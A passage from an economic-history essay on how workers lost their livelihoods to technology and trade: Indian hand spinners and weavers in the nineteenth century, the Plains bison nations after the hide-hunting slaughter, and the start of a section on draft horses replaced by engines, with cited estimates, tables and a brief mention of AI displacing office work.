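Japan and China had to negotiate their tariffs with foreign powers, but nineteenth-century India had no government of its own to negotiate them. The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, gained control of Bengal after the battle of Plassey in 1757 and of most of the subcontinent by the 1850s. The British crown took over in 1858. Over the same century, machines transformed spinning and then weaving, crafts in which India had led the world. Indian spinners and weavers faced the same machines as those in Suffolk and Lancashire, but their government answered to voters in Britain.

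Clingingsmith and Williamson (2005) estimate in *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain’s Industrial Ascent* that India's share of world industrial output fell from about 25 per cent in 1750 to 2 per cent in 1900. India lost its export market first. Its textiles made up about 38 per cent of the West African trade in the 1730s but 3 per cent in the 1840s. British cloth then took much of India's home market, and by about 1900 India was buying more than 40 per cent of Britain's cloth exports.

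### A smaller share of a larger total

A country's share of world output can fall to almost nothing even if it produces as much as before. If India made 25 of the world's 100 units and kept making 25 while the rest of the world raised its output from 75 to 1,225, India's share would fall to 2 per cent. Part of the actual fall in India's share happened this way, because factories in Europe and North America were producing on a new scale.

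The world shares come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who also estimated industrial output per head. His index for India falls from 7 in 1750 to 2 in 1913, while Britain's rises from 10 to 115. India's population grew far too little to offset the fall, so on Bairoch's figures its total industrial output shrank too.

Bairoch had little direct evidence for India, however, and cotton cloth, the main manufacture, tells a milder story. Roy (2011), in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, worked out how much cloth Indians made from the size of the cotton crop:

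yarn spun in India = (acres × yield − cotton exported) × 0.9 × 0.75

cloth woven in India = (yarn spun in India + net imports of yarn) × square yards per pound

In 1860, just over 5 million acres yielded 90 pounds of cotton each, or 454 million pounds. Exports took 204 million. Multiplying the rest by 0.9, to allow for cotton used in quilts and the like, and by 0.75, for waste in spinning, gives 168 million pounds of yarn. Weavers also had 31 million pounds of imported yarn, and at 5.2 square yards to the pound they could make 1,035 million square yards of cloth. The same method gives 1,065 million for 1820, 799 million for 1880 and 1,284 million for 1900. Estimated output therefore fell by a quarter between 1820 and 1880, then rose above its 1820 level by 1900.

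Exports were only 1 or 2 per cent of cloth output in 1795, so their loss ruined particular districts but not the whole industry. Dacca, famous for its muslins, had about 8,400 looms making cloth for export in 1776. By 1846 it had about 4,400 looms making the finer cloths, mostly from imported yarn.

In 1900 a worker in an Indian spinning mill produced over a hundred times as much yarn as a woman at a wheel. India could therefore spin more yarn than ever while most of its spinners lost their work, so output figures alone may not show what happened to the workers.

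### Counting the spinners and weavers

The economist Amiya Bagchi produced the best-known employment figures by comparing a survey of Gangetic Bihar, in eastern India, from 1809–13 with the 1901 census. He reported that the share of people who depended on industry of all kinds, not just textiles, had fallen from 18.6 to 8.5 per cent. Clingingsmith and Williamson found that Bagchi's own breakdown for the earlier date adds up to 21.6 per cent rather than 18.6, with spinners at 10.3, weavers at 2.3 and other trades at 9.0. By 1901 spinners and weavers together were down to 1.3 per cent, while other trades had fallen only to 7.2, so most of the loss was in spinning.

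According to a review in the Indian magazine Frontline, Bagchi defined deindustrialisation as a long reversal of any of three trends, including growth in the industrial population and the spread of machinery. By that definition, India could deindustrialise in one respect while its new mills industrialised it in another.

His evidence drew criticism for years. *The Deindustrialization of India in the Nineteenth Century* (Vicziany, 1979) challenged his method, and *Deindustrialisation in Gangetic Bihar during the nineteenth century* (Krishnamurty, 1985) re-examined the data. The surveyor, Francis Buchanan Hamilton, probably overestimated the population, and with it the number of spinners. Roy stresses that employment counts mix full-time and part-time workers. Women in Bihar earned about 3.25 rupees a year from spinning, mostly in the afternoons, while a male labourer who worked 200 days earned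 about 8. Bihar may also have done worse than other regions. The number of looms in its southern districts halved between about 1810 and 1940, but the number in Madras, in southern India, seems not to have fallen in the nineteenth century.

In 1983 Michael Twomey estimated job losses for the whole of India by working backwards from statistics from after 1880. He assumed that people treated handmade and mill-made cloth as interchangeable, which probably exaggerates how much hand weavers had produced before the mills. But he also assumed higher output per worker than more recent studies do, so his estimate of lost jobs is close to theirs.

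The newest series is in Nagar (2026), *Indian deindustrialization revisited*, published in the Economic History Review in August. Nagar estimates employment from the quantity of cotton and yarn that workers used and how much each worker could plausibly produce. The employment figures below come from an earlier version in Nagar's Oxford thesis, and the last column comes from Roy.

| Year | Hand spinners (millions) | Hand weavers (millions) | Mill workers (millions) | Cloth used per head (square yards) |
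|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 4.35 | 2.65 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 1840 | 3.84 | 2.55 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 1860 | 4.54 | 2.57 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 1880 | 2.89 | 1.68 | 0.04 | 8.2 |
| 1900 | about 0.8 | 2.84 | 0.16 | 10.9 |
| 1920 | about 0.8 | 2.43 | 0.31 | 13.5 |
| 1940 | 0.81 | 2.10 | 0.53 | 15.2 |

The spinner numbers in the table are full-time equivalents, assuming each worker made 37 pounds of yarn a year. Since many women spun part-time, more women lost earnings than the table shows. Even counted this way, hand spinning lost about 3.7 million jobs after 1860, and mills had created only 160,000 by 1900. If about 35 per cent of the population worked, as Nagar assumes, cotton textiles employed about a tenth of the workforce in 1820 and a fortieth in 1940.

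The timing is less certain than it appears in the table, because Nagar's national figures rely heavily on Roy's output series. Roy argues that the area under cotton changed little between 1840 and 1860, yet uses 3.4 million acres for 1840 and 5.0 million for 1860. Only the 1860 figure includes an upward correction for central and southern India. With 5 million acres in both years, Roy's method gives about 1,650 million square yards of cloth in 1840, and output falls by more than a third by 1860.

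Estimates of the crop from the 1830s give some support to Roy's lower figure, and Nagar's separate series for Bengal shows hand weavers using more yarn between the 1820s and 1860. Most of the loss probably came after 1860, but an earlier loss remains possible. In *India and the great divergence*, Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta find a small fall in total industrial output between 1800 and 1830.

The most famous evidence for an early collapse is unreliable. In *Capital*, Karl Marx quoted the sentence "The bones of the cotton-weavers are bleaching the plains of India" and attributed it to William Bentinck, governor-general in 1834–35. The historian Morris D. Morris did not find it in Bentinck's report or papers, and Clingingsmith and Williamson call its source a mystery. The sentence may describe a real local disaster, but it is poor evidence for India as a whole.

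### Why weavers outlasted spinners

Machine yarn was a close substitute for handmade yarn and usually better, because it was more even and broke less often. Indian weavers bought it eagerly. For some decades, hand spinners were protected only because spinning machines handled the short fibres of north Indian cotton badly. When the American Civil War cut off supplies from the southern states in 1861, textile firms adapted their machines to Indian cotton. Hand spinners then had to compete for raw material as well as customers, while railways carried mill yarn inland.

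Few of these women could find other work. Many families did not allow women to work outside the home, and Indian cotton mills, unlike those in most countries, employed mainly men. Nagar describes the loss as small for society because spinning paid so little. But he notes that the price of yarn had to fall a long way before women gave up spinning, which suggests they had no better way to earn money.

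Weavers gained from cheap yarn, and many made cloth that power looms could not easily copy. A man's dhoti was usually plain white and easy to mass-produce, but a woman's sari often had patterns and colours that required frequent changes of thread. A family that saved money on dhotis could spend more on saris. Weavers of plain cloth lacked this protection, and in places with good transport their earnings fell considerably between 1840 and 1880. Many left the trade.

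Nagar collected 593 reports of weavers' earnings, measured in rice, and found no general decline between 1800 and 1940. These reports leave out people who had given up weaving. Many of the 2.84 million weavers in 1900 must also have been too young to work when the losses began in the 1860s.

Hand weaving then lost jobs again, this time because weavers worked faster. After 1900 many of them adopted the flying shuttle, an eighteenth-century English device. By 1940 output per weaver had more than doubled, but sales had grown by only 70 per cent, so employment fell by about a quarter. Demand for hand-woven cloth responded less to price than demand for the mill-made cloth that Bessen studied. In one central Indian town, after officials supplied flying shuttles and prices fell, the weavers' caste resolved to burn the shuttles and return to the old method.

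### Mughal decline, drought and British machines

Clingingsmith and Williamson think India's troubles began before British factories could have caused them. In the eighteenth century the Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of the subcontinent, broke up into rival states. Tax collectors in these states took at least half the harvest, compared with at most about 40 per cent under the empire, and armies took men and bullocks from the fields. Droughts also became more frequent, striking in about one year in ten around 1735 (averaged over half a century) and in more than four in ten by 1813.

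Poor harvests could hurt weavers through the price of grain. Labourers lived close to subsistence, so when grain became dearer, employers had to pay them more money. Foreign buyers would not pay more for Indian cloth, because they could buy it elsewhere. Clingingsmith and Williamson express employment in textiles as

L = (T × p / w)^(1/(1 − γ))

Here T is the level of technology, p the world price of cloth, w the money wage, and γ a number below one that measures how quickly extra workers become less productive. By their estimate, the wage more than doubled relative to the price of cloth between 1765 and 1810. If γ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a doubling of that ratio would cut employment by three-quarters.

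Direct estimates of production show no decline close to that size. Nagar's figures for Bengal show its weavers using slightly more yarn around 1800 than in the first half of the eighteenth century. British purchases of cloth with money raised in India may have hidden some of the decline, but Clingingsmith and Williamson themselves think this effect was small. Their wage series also has no observations between 1750 and 1807, the years that matter most to the argument, so they filled the gap with a straight line. Expensive grain probably did make Indian cloth less competitive, but the evidence is too thin to show by how much.

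They attribute the losses after 1810 mainly to British machinery and cheaper transport, which pushed down the price of cloth. But they argue that India suffered a milder shock than other poor regions. Between the early 1800s and the late 1850s, the price of India's exports relative to its imports rose by about 29 per cent. Egypt's rose two and a half times over a shorter period, giving workers there a much stronger incentive to leave manufacturing for export crops.

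### Trade or technology

In the thesis, Nagar asked whether Indian textile workers would have kept their jobs if India had been closed to trade. Nagar's model divides the economy into raw cotton, spinning, cloth that power looms could make, cloth that they could not, and everything else. Nagar fitted it to historical prices, wages and output, assuming that people bought the two kinds of cloth in fixed proportions, and then used it to estimate employment in two hypothetical Indias without foreign trade. One keeps its spinning wheels and hand looms, and the other adopts modern machines by 1880.

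| Year | Weavers, no trade or machines (millions) | Weavers, machines but no trade (millions) | Weavers, actual history (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 2.36 |
| 1880 | 3.30 | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| 1900 | 4.66 | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| 1940 | 6.48 | 2.52 | 2.28 |

These totals include mill weavers. In 1880 actual employment was 1.61 million below what it would have been with neither trade nor machines. Machines account for 1.45 million of that gap and trade for 0.16 million, or about 10 per cent. Trade's share was 20 per cent in 1900 and 6 per cent in 1940. Most spinners would still have lost their work if India had had machines but no foreign trade. Without machines they would have kept it, but Indians would have had much less cloth.

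The result depends heavily on when the hypothetical closed India adopts machines. In 1860, before it has any, trade accounts for the whole gap of 0.69 million. If it adopted them only after 1880, trade would also account for the whole 1880 gap of 1.61 million. Nagar acknowledges that nearly all of India's textile machinery and many of its skilled staff came from abroad, so a country without trade would have struggled to mechanise as well. He answers that other simplifications in the model exaggerate the harm from trade. The model is good evidence that machines would eventually have destroyed most of these jobs, but weaker evidence that they would have done so by 1880.

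### What tariffs could have done

Indian nationalists blamed British policy, among them Dadabhai Naoroji and Romesh Dutt in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, in the 1940s. They had reason to complain of a double standard. Between 1701 and 1722 Parliament had shut most Indian cottons out of the English market to protect English producers. But in 1882, after pressure from Lancashire, the colonial government abolished India's duties on imported cotton goods. When it needed the revenue in the 1890s, it restored a duty but put an equal tax on cloth from Indian mills so that the mills would gain no advantage. That tax lasted until the mid-1920s.

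This is strong evidence that India did not control its own policy, whatever its effect on employment. A small duty would not have saved hand spinners from machines that multiplied output per worker a hundredfold. But the people whose work was at stake could not impose even that, while their competitors could vote for the Parliament that decided against it.

Later events give some idea of what tariffs could do. After the First World War Britain let the government in Delhi, still run by British officials, set its own tariffs, and by the 1930s it had raised them sharply. By Nagar's estimates, imports fell from 23 per cent of the cotton cloth market by value in 1920 to 7 per cent in 1940, while the share of Indian mills rose from 28 to 50 per cent. The mills gained about 220,000 workers, and hand weaving lost about 330,000. Tariffs had protected Indian mill owners from Lancashire, but they could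 not stop hand weavers from losing work to Indian mills or to the flying shuttles that hand weavers themselves used.

Nearly 60 per cent of India's mill workers were in Bombay Presidency, in the west, so a spinner or weaver in Bihar could lose work to Bombay instead of Manchester. Bihar could not tax cloth from Bombay, just as India had been unable to protect itself from British cloth. Self-government for India would have brought decisions about trade policy closer to her, but Bombay's mill owners, who worked with the nationalists for protection, would have had much more influence over them than she would.

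Tariff control was not essential for building mills either. Japan, which regained it only in 1911, built a cotton industry that overtook India's between the wars. But Japan's government could promote industry in other ways, while India's rulers did little to help its manufacturers. A self-governing India could also have used tariffs to slow the change. A delay of twenty years would have let many spinners stay in their trade until old age, as English bootmakers did.

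After 1947, independent India chose to protect hand weavers by restricting investment in mill weaving, which limited the growth of the modern industry. Whether or not this was wise, weavers now had a government that considered their survival worth that loss. Most hand spinners had lost their trade two generations earlier.

### Who adapted

Hand spinners did not adapt: most lost their income, and the new mill jobs went mainly to men. Hand weaving adapted as an occupation and still employed about four times as many people as the cotton mills in 1940, but this was little help to someone weaving plain cloth in the 1860s.

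Cloth buyers gained most clearly. Average use of cotton cloth tripled between 1820 and 1940, and nearly everyone bought it, even the families of former spinners. Buyers could probably have compensated the spinners, but nobody did. If 8 million part-time spinners had each lost the 3.25 rupees a year that women earned in Bihar around 1810, replacing their income would have cost 26 million rupees a year. That is about 8 per cent of the value of the cotton cloth that Indians used in 1880, by Nagar's estimate. Higher prices by 1880 would have raised the cost, but the change might still have passed the compensation test.

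For India as a nation, living standards had a mixed record. Broadberry and colleagues find income per head fell during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and stabilised in the nineteenth. It was over 60 per cent of Britain's in 1600 and under 15 per cent by 1871, so much of the gap opened before the power loom. India also built one of the world's largest cotton industries, whose gains came partly at the expense of people elsewhere. In 1900 its net yarn exports, much of them to China, equalled the output of about 6.5 million hand spinners. Indian mills may therefore have put more people out of work abroad than British and Indian machines together did in India.

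The British Empire as a whole probably grew richer, since Lancashire gained a vast market and Indians gained cheap cloth. If the empire is counted as one unit, the usual excuse that a government has no power to tax or pay people abroad does not apply. Parliament had authority over both Lancashire and India, so it could have taxed the mill owners who gained and helped the spinners who lost, but of these two groups only the mill owners had votes.

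## The bison nations of the Great Plains: adapting once, then losing the means to adapt

Hand spinners in India lost their trade under a government that did not answer to them, and the Native nations of the Great Plains, the grasslands east of the Rocky Mountains, lost most of what they lived on. People there had hunted bison for at least 10,000 years and used the animals for food, clothing, shelter and tools. Hunters all but exterminated the last great herds between 1871 and 1883, little more than a century after the same nations had taken up the horse and built new economies on it. A history that ended in 1800 could present them as a model of adaptation, but by 1890 they were poor and living on reservations.

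### New economies on horseback

Before they had horses, Plains hunters travelled on foot and used dogs to carry their belongings. Spanish colonists brought horses to New Mexico, and the animals spread north through trade and theft. Apaches were skilled riders by the 1650s, and horses reached the far north of the Plains by the 1750s. In *The Rise and Fall of Plains Indian Horse Cultures*, Hämäläinen (2003) attributes part of the horse's advantage over the dog to its source of energy. A dog eats meat that its owner must first hunt, whereas a horse eats grass, which was abundant on the Plains.

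Comanches went furthest in adapting to the horse. They moved down from the Rocky Mountains in the early eighteenth century, and within a generation they hunted, travelled and fought on horseback. They raided Spanish and later Mexican ranches and sold the horses and mules to other nations and to American traders. At one fair in 1847 they reportedly sold 1,500 mules to the Osages for goods worth $75,000. An average Comanche or Kiowa family in the early nineteenth century owned about 35 horses and mules, several times what it needed for hunting and transport.

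Some nations gave up other ways of living to hunt on horseback. The Cheyennes had been village farmers on the Missouri River, but by 1810 they had become full-time mounted hunters. In a Cheyenne tradition, the creator Maheo tells the priests that they may have horses, but warns that "everything will be changed for you forever". He says they will have to keep moving to find pasture, and other nations will fight them for it.

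### Who lost in the horse age

Maheo's warning came true. In Texas, Apaches destroyed their trading rivals, the Jumanos, as a separate people. Comanches then drove nearly all the Apaches off the southern Plains by the early 1760s, partly because Apache gardens occupied river valleys whose grass and water the Comanche herds needed. As with Japan and Korea, when one nation gained standing, its neighbour often lost it.

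The Mandans, Hidatsas and Arikaras kept farming in villages along the Missouri and had only one or two horses per household. Mounted Lakotas, the western branch of the Sioux, besieged the villages and took corn as tribute. Fear of attack kept the villagers crowded together, which made it easy for disease to spread. The smallpox epidemic of 1837–38 killed half the Arikaras and nearly all the Mandans.

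Horses also divided people within nations. A family needed at least six horses to live fully on horseback: one for hunting, two for riding and three to haul the tent and belongings. On the northern Plains, where winters killed many horses, most families had between one and five. Wealthy Blackfoot men lent horses to poorer hunters and took at least half of the bison robes in return, sometimes all of them. They also used horses to pay for marriages, because more wives could prepare more robes for sale. The Blackfeet called any wife after a man's third a "slave wife". Comanches and Kiowas captured hundreds of people in Mexico and Texas and put them to work with the herds, and these captives probably would not have seen their captors' success as their own.

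By the mid-nineteenth century the new economy was also failing in the south. Large horse herds competed with bison for winter grazing, and hunters killed more bison for the robe trade. Hämäläinen reports that bison were seriously depleted in Texas by the 1830s and that periodic famines struck the southern and central Plains by the 1850s. Hungry Comanches could not rebuild their numbers after epidemics, and their population fell from about 20,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 5,000 in the 1860s.

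Lakotas did better, partly because hard winters limited their herds to about twenty horses per household. They still had good hunting in the 1860s, and they and their allies inflicted major defeats on the United States in 1868 and 1876. So although the horse economy had serious weaknesses, it had not collapsed everywhere before the hide hunters came.

### The railway and the tannery

Settlers had taken more than a century to remove the bison east of the Mississippi. In the 1860s the Union Pacific Railroad crossed the Plains and permanently divided the remaining animals into a northern and a southern herd. It also brought hunters in and carried their goods out, but at first they had little worth shipping, since meat spoiled and only the thick winter coats sold well, as robes.

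Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, uses a short calculation to show why ordinary hunting should not have emptied the Plains so quickly. Suppose that there was room for 15 million bison and that a small herd with plenty of grass grew by 20 per cent a year. Growth slows as the land fills up, so the yearly increase is largest when the herd is at half its maximum size:

yearly increase = 0.2 × 7.5 million × (1 − 7.5/15) = 750,000

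Hunters could have taken that many every year without shrinking the herd. William Hornaday, a Smithsonian taxidermist who wrote the classic 1889 account of the slaughter, put the kill before 1870 at fewer than 500,000 a year. These figures are hard to reconcile with the famines in the south. The calculation treats the Plains as one pasture and leaves out drought, disease and competition from horses. But it still suggests that the collapse of the 1870s had a new cause.

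In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn bison hides into leather. New York tanners had tried and failed, according to a report in the London *Times* in August 1872. Factories used the tough leather for the belts that drove their machines, and armies probably used it for boot soles. Hunters could now sell hides taken in any season.

A flood of hides would normally push down their price and send some hunters home. This did not happen, because bison leather competed with cattle leather in a world market so large that even millions of extra hides made little difference. Taylor's model assumes that a person keeps hunting as long as

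p × α × S ≥ w

where p is the price of a hide, α the hunter's skill, S the size of the herd and w the wage in other work. As S falls, the less skilled give up first, but the best can keep going until very few animals are left. If the price doubles, they can keep going until the herd is half as large as the one at which they would otherwise have stopped.

Trade figures support this account. Between 1872 and 1879, the American share of raw hides imported by Britain and France rose from almost nothing by nearly five percentage points. Taylor estimates that hunters killed nearly 9 million bison between 1871 and 1883 to supply about 6 million hides for export. Nobody counted the herds, so estimates of the decline vary. Taylor puts the population at 10 to 15 million in about 1865. Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, estimate that it fell from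 about 8 million to fewer than 500 in under two decades.

### Treaties and the army

The bison nations had tried to protect themselves against this. In the late 1860s they signed treaties, the most important at Medicine Lodge in 1867 and Fort Laramie in 1868. They gave up large territories in return for yearly payments, public services and an exclusive right to hunt the herds. Many of the treaties barred settlers from hunting bison.

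The federal government did not enforce them. Secretary of the Interior Columbus Delano refused to keep hide hunters off Sioux land. In 1873 he wrote that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would push Native people into farming. The following year Congress passed a bill that reserved female bison on federal land for Native hunters, but President Ulysses Grant let it lapse by not signing it.

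Patrolling the Plains would have been difficult, but the government did limit hunting elsewhere, holding the seal hunt on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to 100,000 animals a year. Most bison hides went abroad, and Taylor suggests that officials could have taxed them at the ports instead of policing the hunters.

Scholars disagree about how much of the killing the army did. Generals said openly that losing the bison would weaken Native resistance and, according to Feir and colleagues, encouraged troops to shoot the animals for food, sport or practice. Hämäläinen describes soldiers protecting and supplying hide hunters in Comanche and Kiowa country. Taylor, however, says that nobody has found secret orders to destroy the herds, and that the known cases involve soldiers killing tens or hundreds of animals, not millions.

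Feir and colleagues suggest that soldiers did more of the killing in the north, where hide exports were only a tenth of those from the south. But the robe trade had already shrunk the northern herd, so low exports are weak evidence of killing by soldiers. Commercial hunters probably killed most of the bison. The army contributed more by helping these hunters and defeating the people who would have kept them out than by killing bison itself.

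### Heights, deaths and work

By the early 1880s people on the Plains were eating their horses and mules, and even old clothing. Some collected bison bones and sold them for fertiliser. Feir and colleagues measured the longer-term effects of the slaughter by comparing nations that had relied on bison and lived where the slaughter was rapid with Native nations that had never relied on them. Nations that lived among bison but depended mainly on farming, such as the Mandans, did not count as reliant.

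Their earliest evidence comes from the anthropologist Franz Boas, whose team measured about 15,000 Native Americans around the 1890s. Feir and colleagues used almost 9,000 of these records. Before the slaughter, adults in the bison nations were among the tallest people in the world, about 2.7 cm taller than adults in the other nations. Much as Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities, they compared birth cohorts by subtracting the change in height in the other nations from the change in the bison nations, adjusting for age and sex. The last wild herds disappeared in 1883, but the later cohorts were born after 1886 because pemmican, a preserved mixture of dried bison meat, fat and berries, could keep for about three years.

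| Outcome | Bison nations compared with other Native nations |
|---|---|
| Height of people born after 1886 | 2.6 to 2.9 cm lost |
| Children's deaths, mothers born after 1871 | 16 percentage points higher |
| Men aged 20–65 with an occupation, 1900 | 19 points lower |
| The same, men born after 1871 only | 19 points lower |
| Income per head on reservations, 1945–2019 | about 25 per cent lower |

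The loss in height was about as large as the earlier advantage. However, Boas's team finished measuring in 1903, so people born after 1886 were still children or teenagers. They were short for their age, but some may have caught up later. Among those aged 5 to 20, the estimated loss was about 1.9 cm.

Survivorship bias may also have hidden part of the damage, since children who died early were never measured. The true loss of height was nearer 3.5 cm if 15 per cent of the youngest group had died and would have been fairly short had they lived, or nearer 2 cm if the deaths were among older people instead.

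The figures for deaths and work come from the 1900 census. Feir and colleagues could not use them to compare the nations before and after the slaughter, so they adjusted for differences in geography, culture and contact with settlers. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of cohorts, but it supports the same conclusion. Girls also outnumbered boys by a wider margin in the bison nations, which often happens when mothers are badly undernourished, because male babies are less likely to survive.

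When the herds disappeared from the Plains, the next cohort lost its livelihood along with the incumbents. Men who had been children then were about as far behind in 1900 as working-age men in general. Automatic telephone exchanges, by contrast, had done little harm to the next cohort's employment.

The income gap has lasted much longer than any working life, and Feir and colleagues found no sign of it closing between 1945 and 2019. It is about $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars. (The 25 per cent is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a gap of about 22 per cent.) The gap remained when they allowed for the quality of farmland, the drought and erosion of the 1930s, and the Dawes Act of 1887, under which the government divided many reservations into private plots.

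### Movement, credit and what people could do next

When work disappears in one place, people usually recover by moving or by taking up something else. Moving to another region reduced the losses of displaced Swedish ironworkers, for example. The federal government made both moving and changing work difficult for Native Americans, who generally needed permission from the official in charge of their reservation, known as an Indian agent, to leave it. The Indian Citizenship Act of 1924 gave free movement only to those born after it, and Congress did not confirm the right for everyone until 1940, when a Lakota man who had been twenty in 1883 would have been seventy-seven.

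Cattle ranching was the obvious new occupation for skilled riders with grassland, but it required money to buy animals, and some agents opposed it. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency in charge of reservations, instead paid for farming tools and seed, although many of these nations had little experience of farming. By 1930 men from the bison nations were as likely as other Native men to work in agriculture, but 11 percentage points less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction.

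To test whether credit would have helped, Feir and colleagues measured the distance from each reservation to the nearest bank in 1870. Among employed men in 1930, those from bison nations closer to a bank were less likely to work in farming and more likely to work in industries that needed capital. Their nations also had higher incomes more than a century after 1870. Each doubling of the distance to a bank widened the income gap by about ten percentage points.

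The evidence on income is suggestive at best. The estimate passes only a loose statistical test, and it becomes smaller and uncertain after accounting for how densely settled the area was in 1870. Distance to a bank also doesn't measure whether the bank would lend to Native customers. The evidence on occupations is stronger, and it fits the history of ranching.

Without loans, people sold what they had. Reports from 1915 to 1920 show that bison nations got a larger share of their income than other nations did from selling or leasing land, selling livestock and receiving government rations. This kept people fed, but families that sold their land had less to earn a living from the next year, and those living on rations depended on officials who often delivered them late or not at all.

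The bison nations regained some political standing long after they lost the economy that had supported them. Laws of 1934 and 1975 gave Native nations more control over their land, schools, police and health services. Differences in how far nations used these powers explain little of the income gap.

### The same decades for the United States

For the United States as a whole, the late nineteenth century counts as a success. Railways joined the two coasts, industry expanded, and farmers and ranchers settled grasslands that had been less than 1 per cent farmland in 1860. The losses on the Plains hardly affect average national income. The 1900 census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in a population of 76 million, or 0.3 per cent. If they had all lost their entire income, the average would have fallen by at most about 0.3 per cent, which a few months of ordinary growth would have made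 up.

Many people in the bison nations were not U.S. citizens, since Congress did not extend citizenship to all Native Americans until 1924. An account of how well American citizens adapted could therefore leave out many of the people harmed by that adaptation.

The national record was also mixed in other ways. By one estimate, which later researchers have disputed, the average height of American men fell by nearly 4 cm between 1830 and 1890. Settlers' prosperity also varied from place to place. After 1890, counties around the bison nations' reservations attracted far fewer white residents, banks and factories than counties around other reservations.

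The United States might well have passed the compensation test, since the land was worth a great deal to its new owners. The bison nations also had more than a theoretical claim to payment. Unlike the British hand-loom weavers, whom officials had never promised anything, they had signed treaties that set out what they would receive. The government that owed them this also collected taxes from the people who gained.

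### Conquest or technology

The United States' conquest of the bison nations explains much of their poverty compared with white Americans. It does not so easily explain why they did worse than other Native nations, which had also lost land and lived under American rule. This difference makes it harder to argue that a European tanning method had little to do with the bison nations' poverty.

Some nations suffered a harsher conquest than others, so Feir and colleagues also adjusted for when railways arrived, when nations gave up land, how many settlers came and whether the government had forced separate peoples onto one reservation. The estimated income gap then fell from about 25 to 17 per cent and became less certain. When they instead adjusted for battles before the slaughter and how far people had been driven from their homelands, the gap was about 20 per cent.

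These adjustments may remove too much, because some of what looks like the effect of conquest was an effect of losing the bison. Hungry people were easier to defeat and less able to refuse when officials wanted their land. Hämäläinen describes the army's last major campaign against the Comanches and Kiowas, in the winter of 1874–75, as the defeat of people who could no longer feed or defend themselves.

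The killing accelerated in 1871 because of the tanning method, and the people with most to lose could not stop it because they were being conquered. If the treaties had held, a new use for bison hides would have made the nations' main resource more valuable. They knew how to sell to distant markets, as Comanches had done with mules and Lakotas with tens of thousands of robes a year. They might still have killed too many animals, as the northern nations had already done to pay for guns during their wars over horses. But they would have earned the income from the hides and could have bought cattle with it.

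## Draft horses: the worker that was replaced altogether

While mounted hunters on the Plains were losing the bison, most American farmers were ploughing with horses and mules. These animals kept their work through a century of new machinery, then lost nearly all of it to engines. The engine was a general substitute, a technology that can replace a worker in nearly all of that worker's tasks. A displaced hand spinner or telephone operator could look for another trade, but by the 1950s there was little work left that justified the cost of feeding a horse.

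Since the 1980s economists have argued about whether human workers could be replaced altogether, as draft horses were. The comparison has limits, because a horse earns no wage, owns nothing and never had any say over its future, and some of these differences are part of the debate.

### How canals and railways made work for horses

Until about 1900, new machinery usually raised the demand for horses. On the canals that spread across England after 1750, a horse could tow about fifty times the weight it could pull in a cart. This made carriage cheaper, and people sent so many more goods that the total number of horses at work held steady or grew, though some observers had expected carriers to need far fewer. Demand for transport was elastic, as demand for cloth was when power looms lowered its price.

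Railways competed with horses more directly. Early in 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway opened between the two cities that year, and by 1833 only one coach was left. In 1831 the owner of a coach service expected "annihilation", which was about right for long-distance coaching. But trains ran only between stations, and horses had to haul goods and passengers the last few miles. So although the railway displaced coaching on the Liverpool road, horse work in English transport as a whole quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

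American numbers grew even faster. The farm census figures in the US Department of Agriculture's table *Horses and Mules* show 4.3 million animals in 1840 and 21.5 million in 1900. The human population grew from 17 million to 76 million in the same years, so the country went from one horse or mule for every four people to one for every three and a half. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine an economist of the early 1900s using this record to dismiss any worry about engines as the "lump of equine labor fallacy". The phrase plays on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to be done. The economist would have been wrong, because engines replaced the animals over the next sixty years.

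### How many horses disappeared, and when

The table combines farm census data with estimates from *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), the standard economic history of the American tractor. The last figure in the final column is for 1960.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Change since previous row | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm draught power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
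| 1910 | 24.0 | | | |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +5% | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −26% | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −45% | 46.9% | 88% |
| 1959 | 2.9 | −61% | 72.3% | 97% |

Writers give different totals, mostly because they count different animals. Nearly all the figures quoted for "horses" include mules. The census counted only farm animals, and adding the estimated 2.1 million that worked in cities, mines and elsewhere in 1920 gives the often-quoted peak of 27.3 million. That peak is usually compared with the 3 million of 1960, which covers only farm animals, but by then few horses worked anywhere else.

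The date of the peak also depends on the series used. Annual estimates put the farm peak at 26.7 million in 1918. The national total, which includes city horses, probably peaked a few years earlier at around 29 million, because cities had already begun to replace theirs by 1918. Working animals aged three and over did not peak until 1923, when the last large crops of colts had grown up. The number of farm horses and mules per person was already falling after 1900. The fall to 1960 is between 86 and 90 per cent in every series.

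Andy Jones's *Horses*, a five-minute talk published in December 2025, describes a much more abrupt decline. Jones, an early researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says that engines improved steadily for two centuries, and then "between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the US disappeared". The census shows a fall of 60 per cent between those years. Later in the talk, Jones says that there were 25 million horses in 1920 and that 93 per cent of them disappeared, but the 1959 count was 88 per cent below the 1920 count, and that fall took almost forty years.

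The decline on farms was fairly steady, with 6.3 million animals lost in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the 1950s. This doesn't fit Jones's conclusion that "Equivalence to horses was sudden." The decline off the farm fits it better, since the estimated number of horses there fell by more than four-fifths between 1920 and 1925, from 2.1 million to 380,000. Jones was also making a comparison with office work. Within six months, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was answering 80 per cent of the questions that new staff used to put to Jones and other long-serving colleagues.

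### Why tractors took forty years

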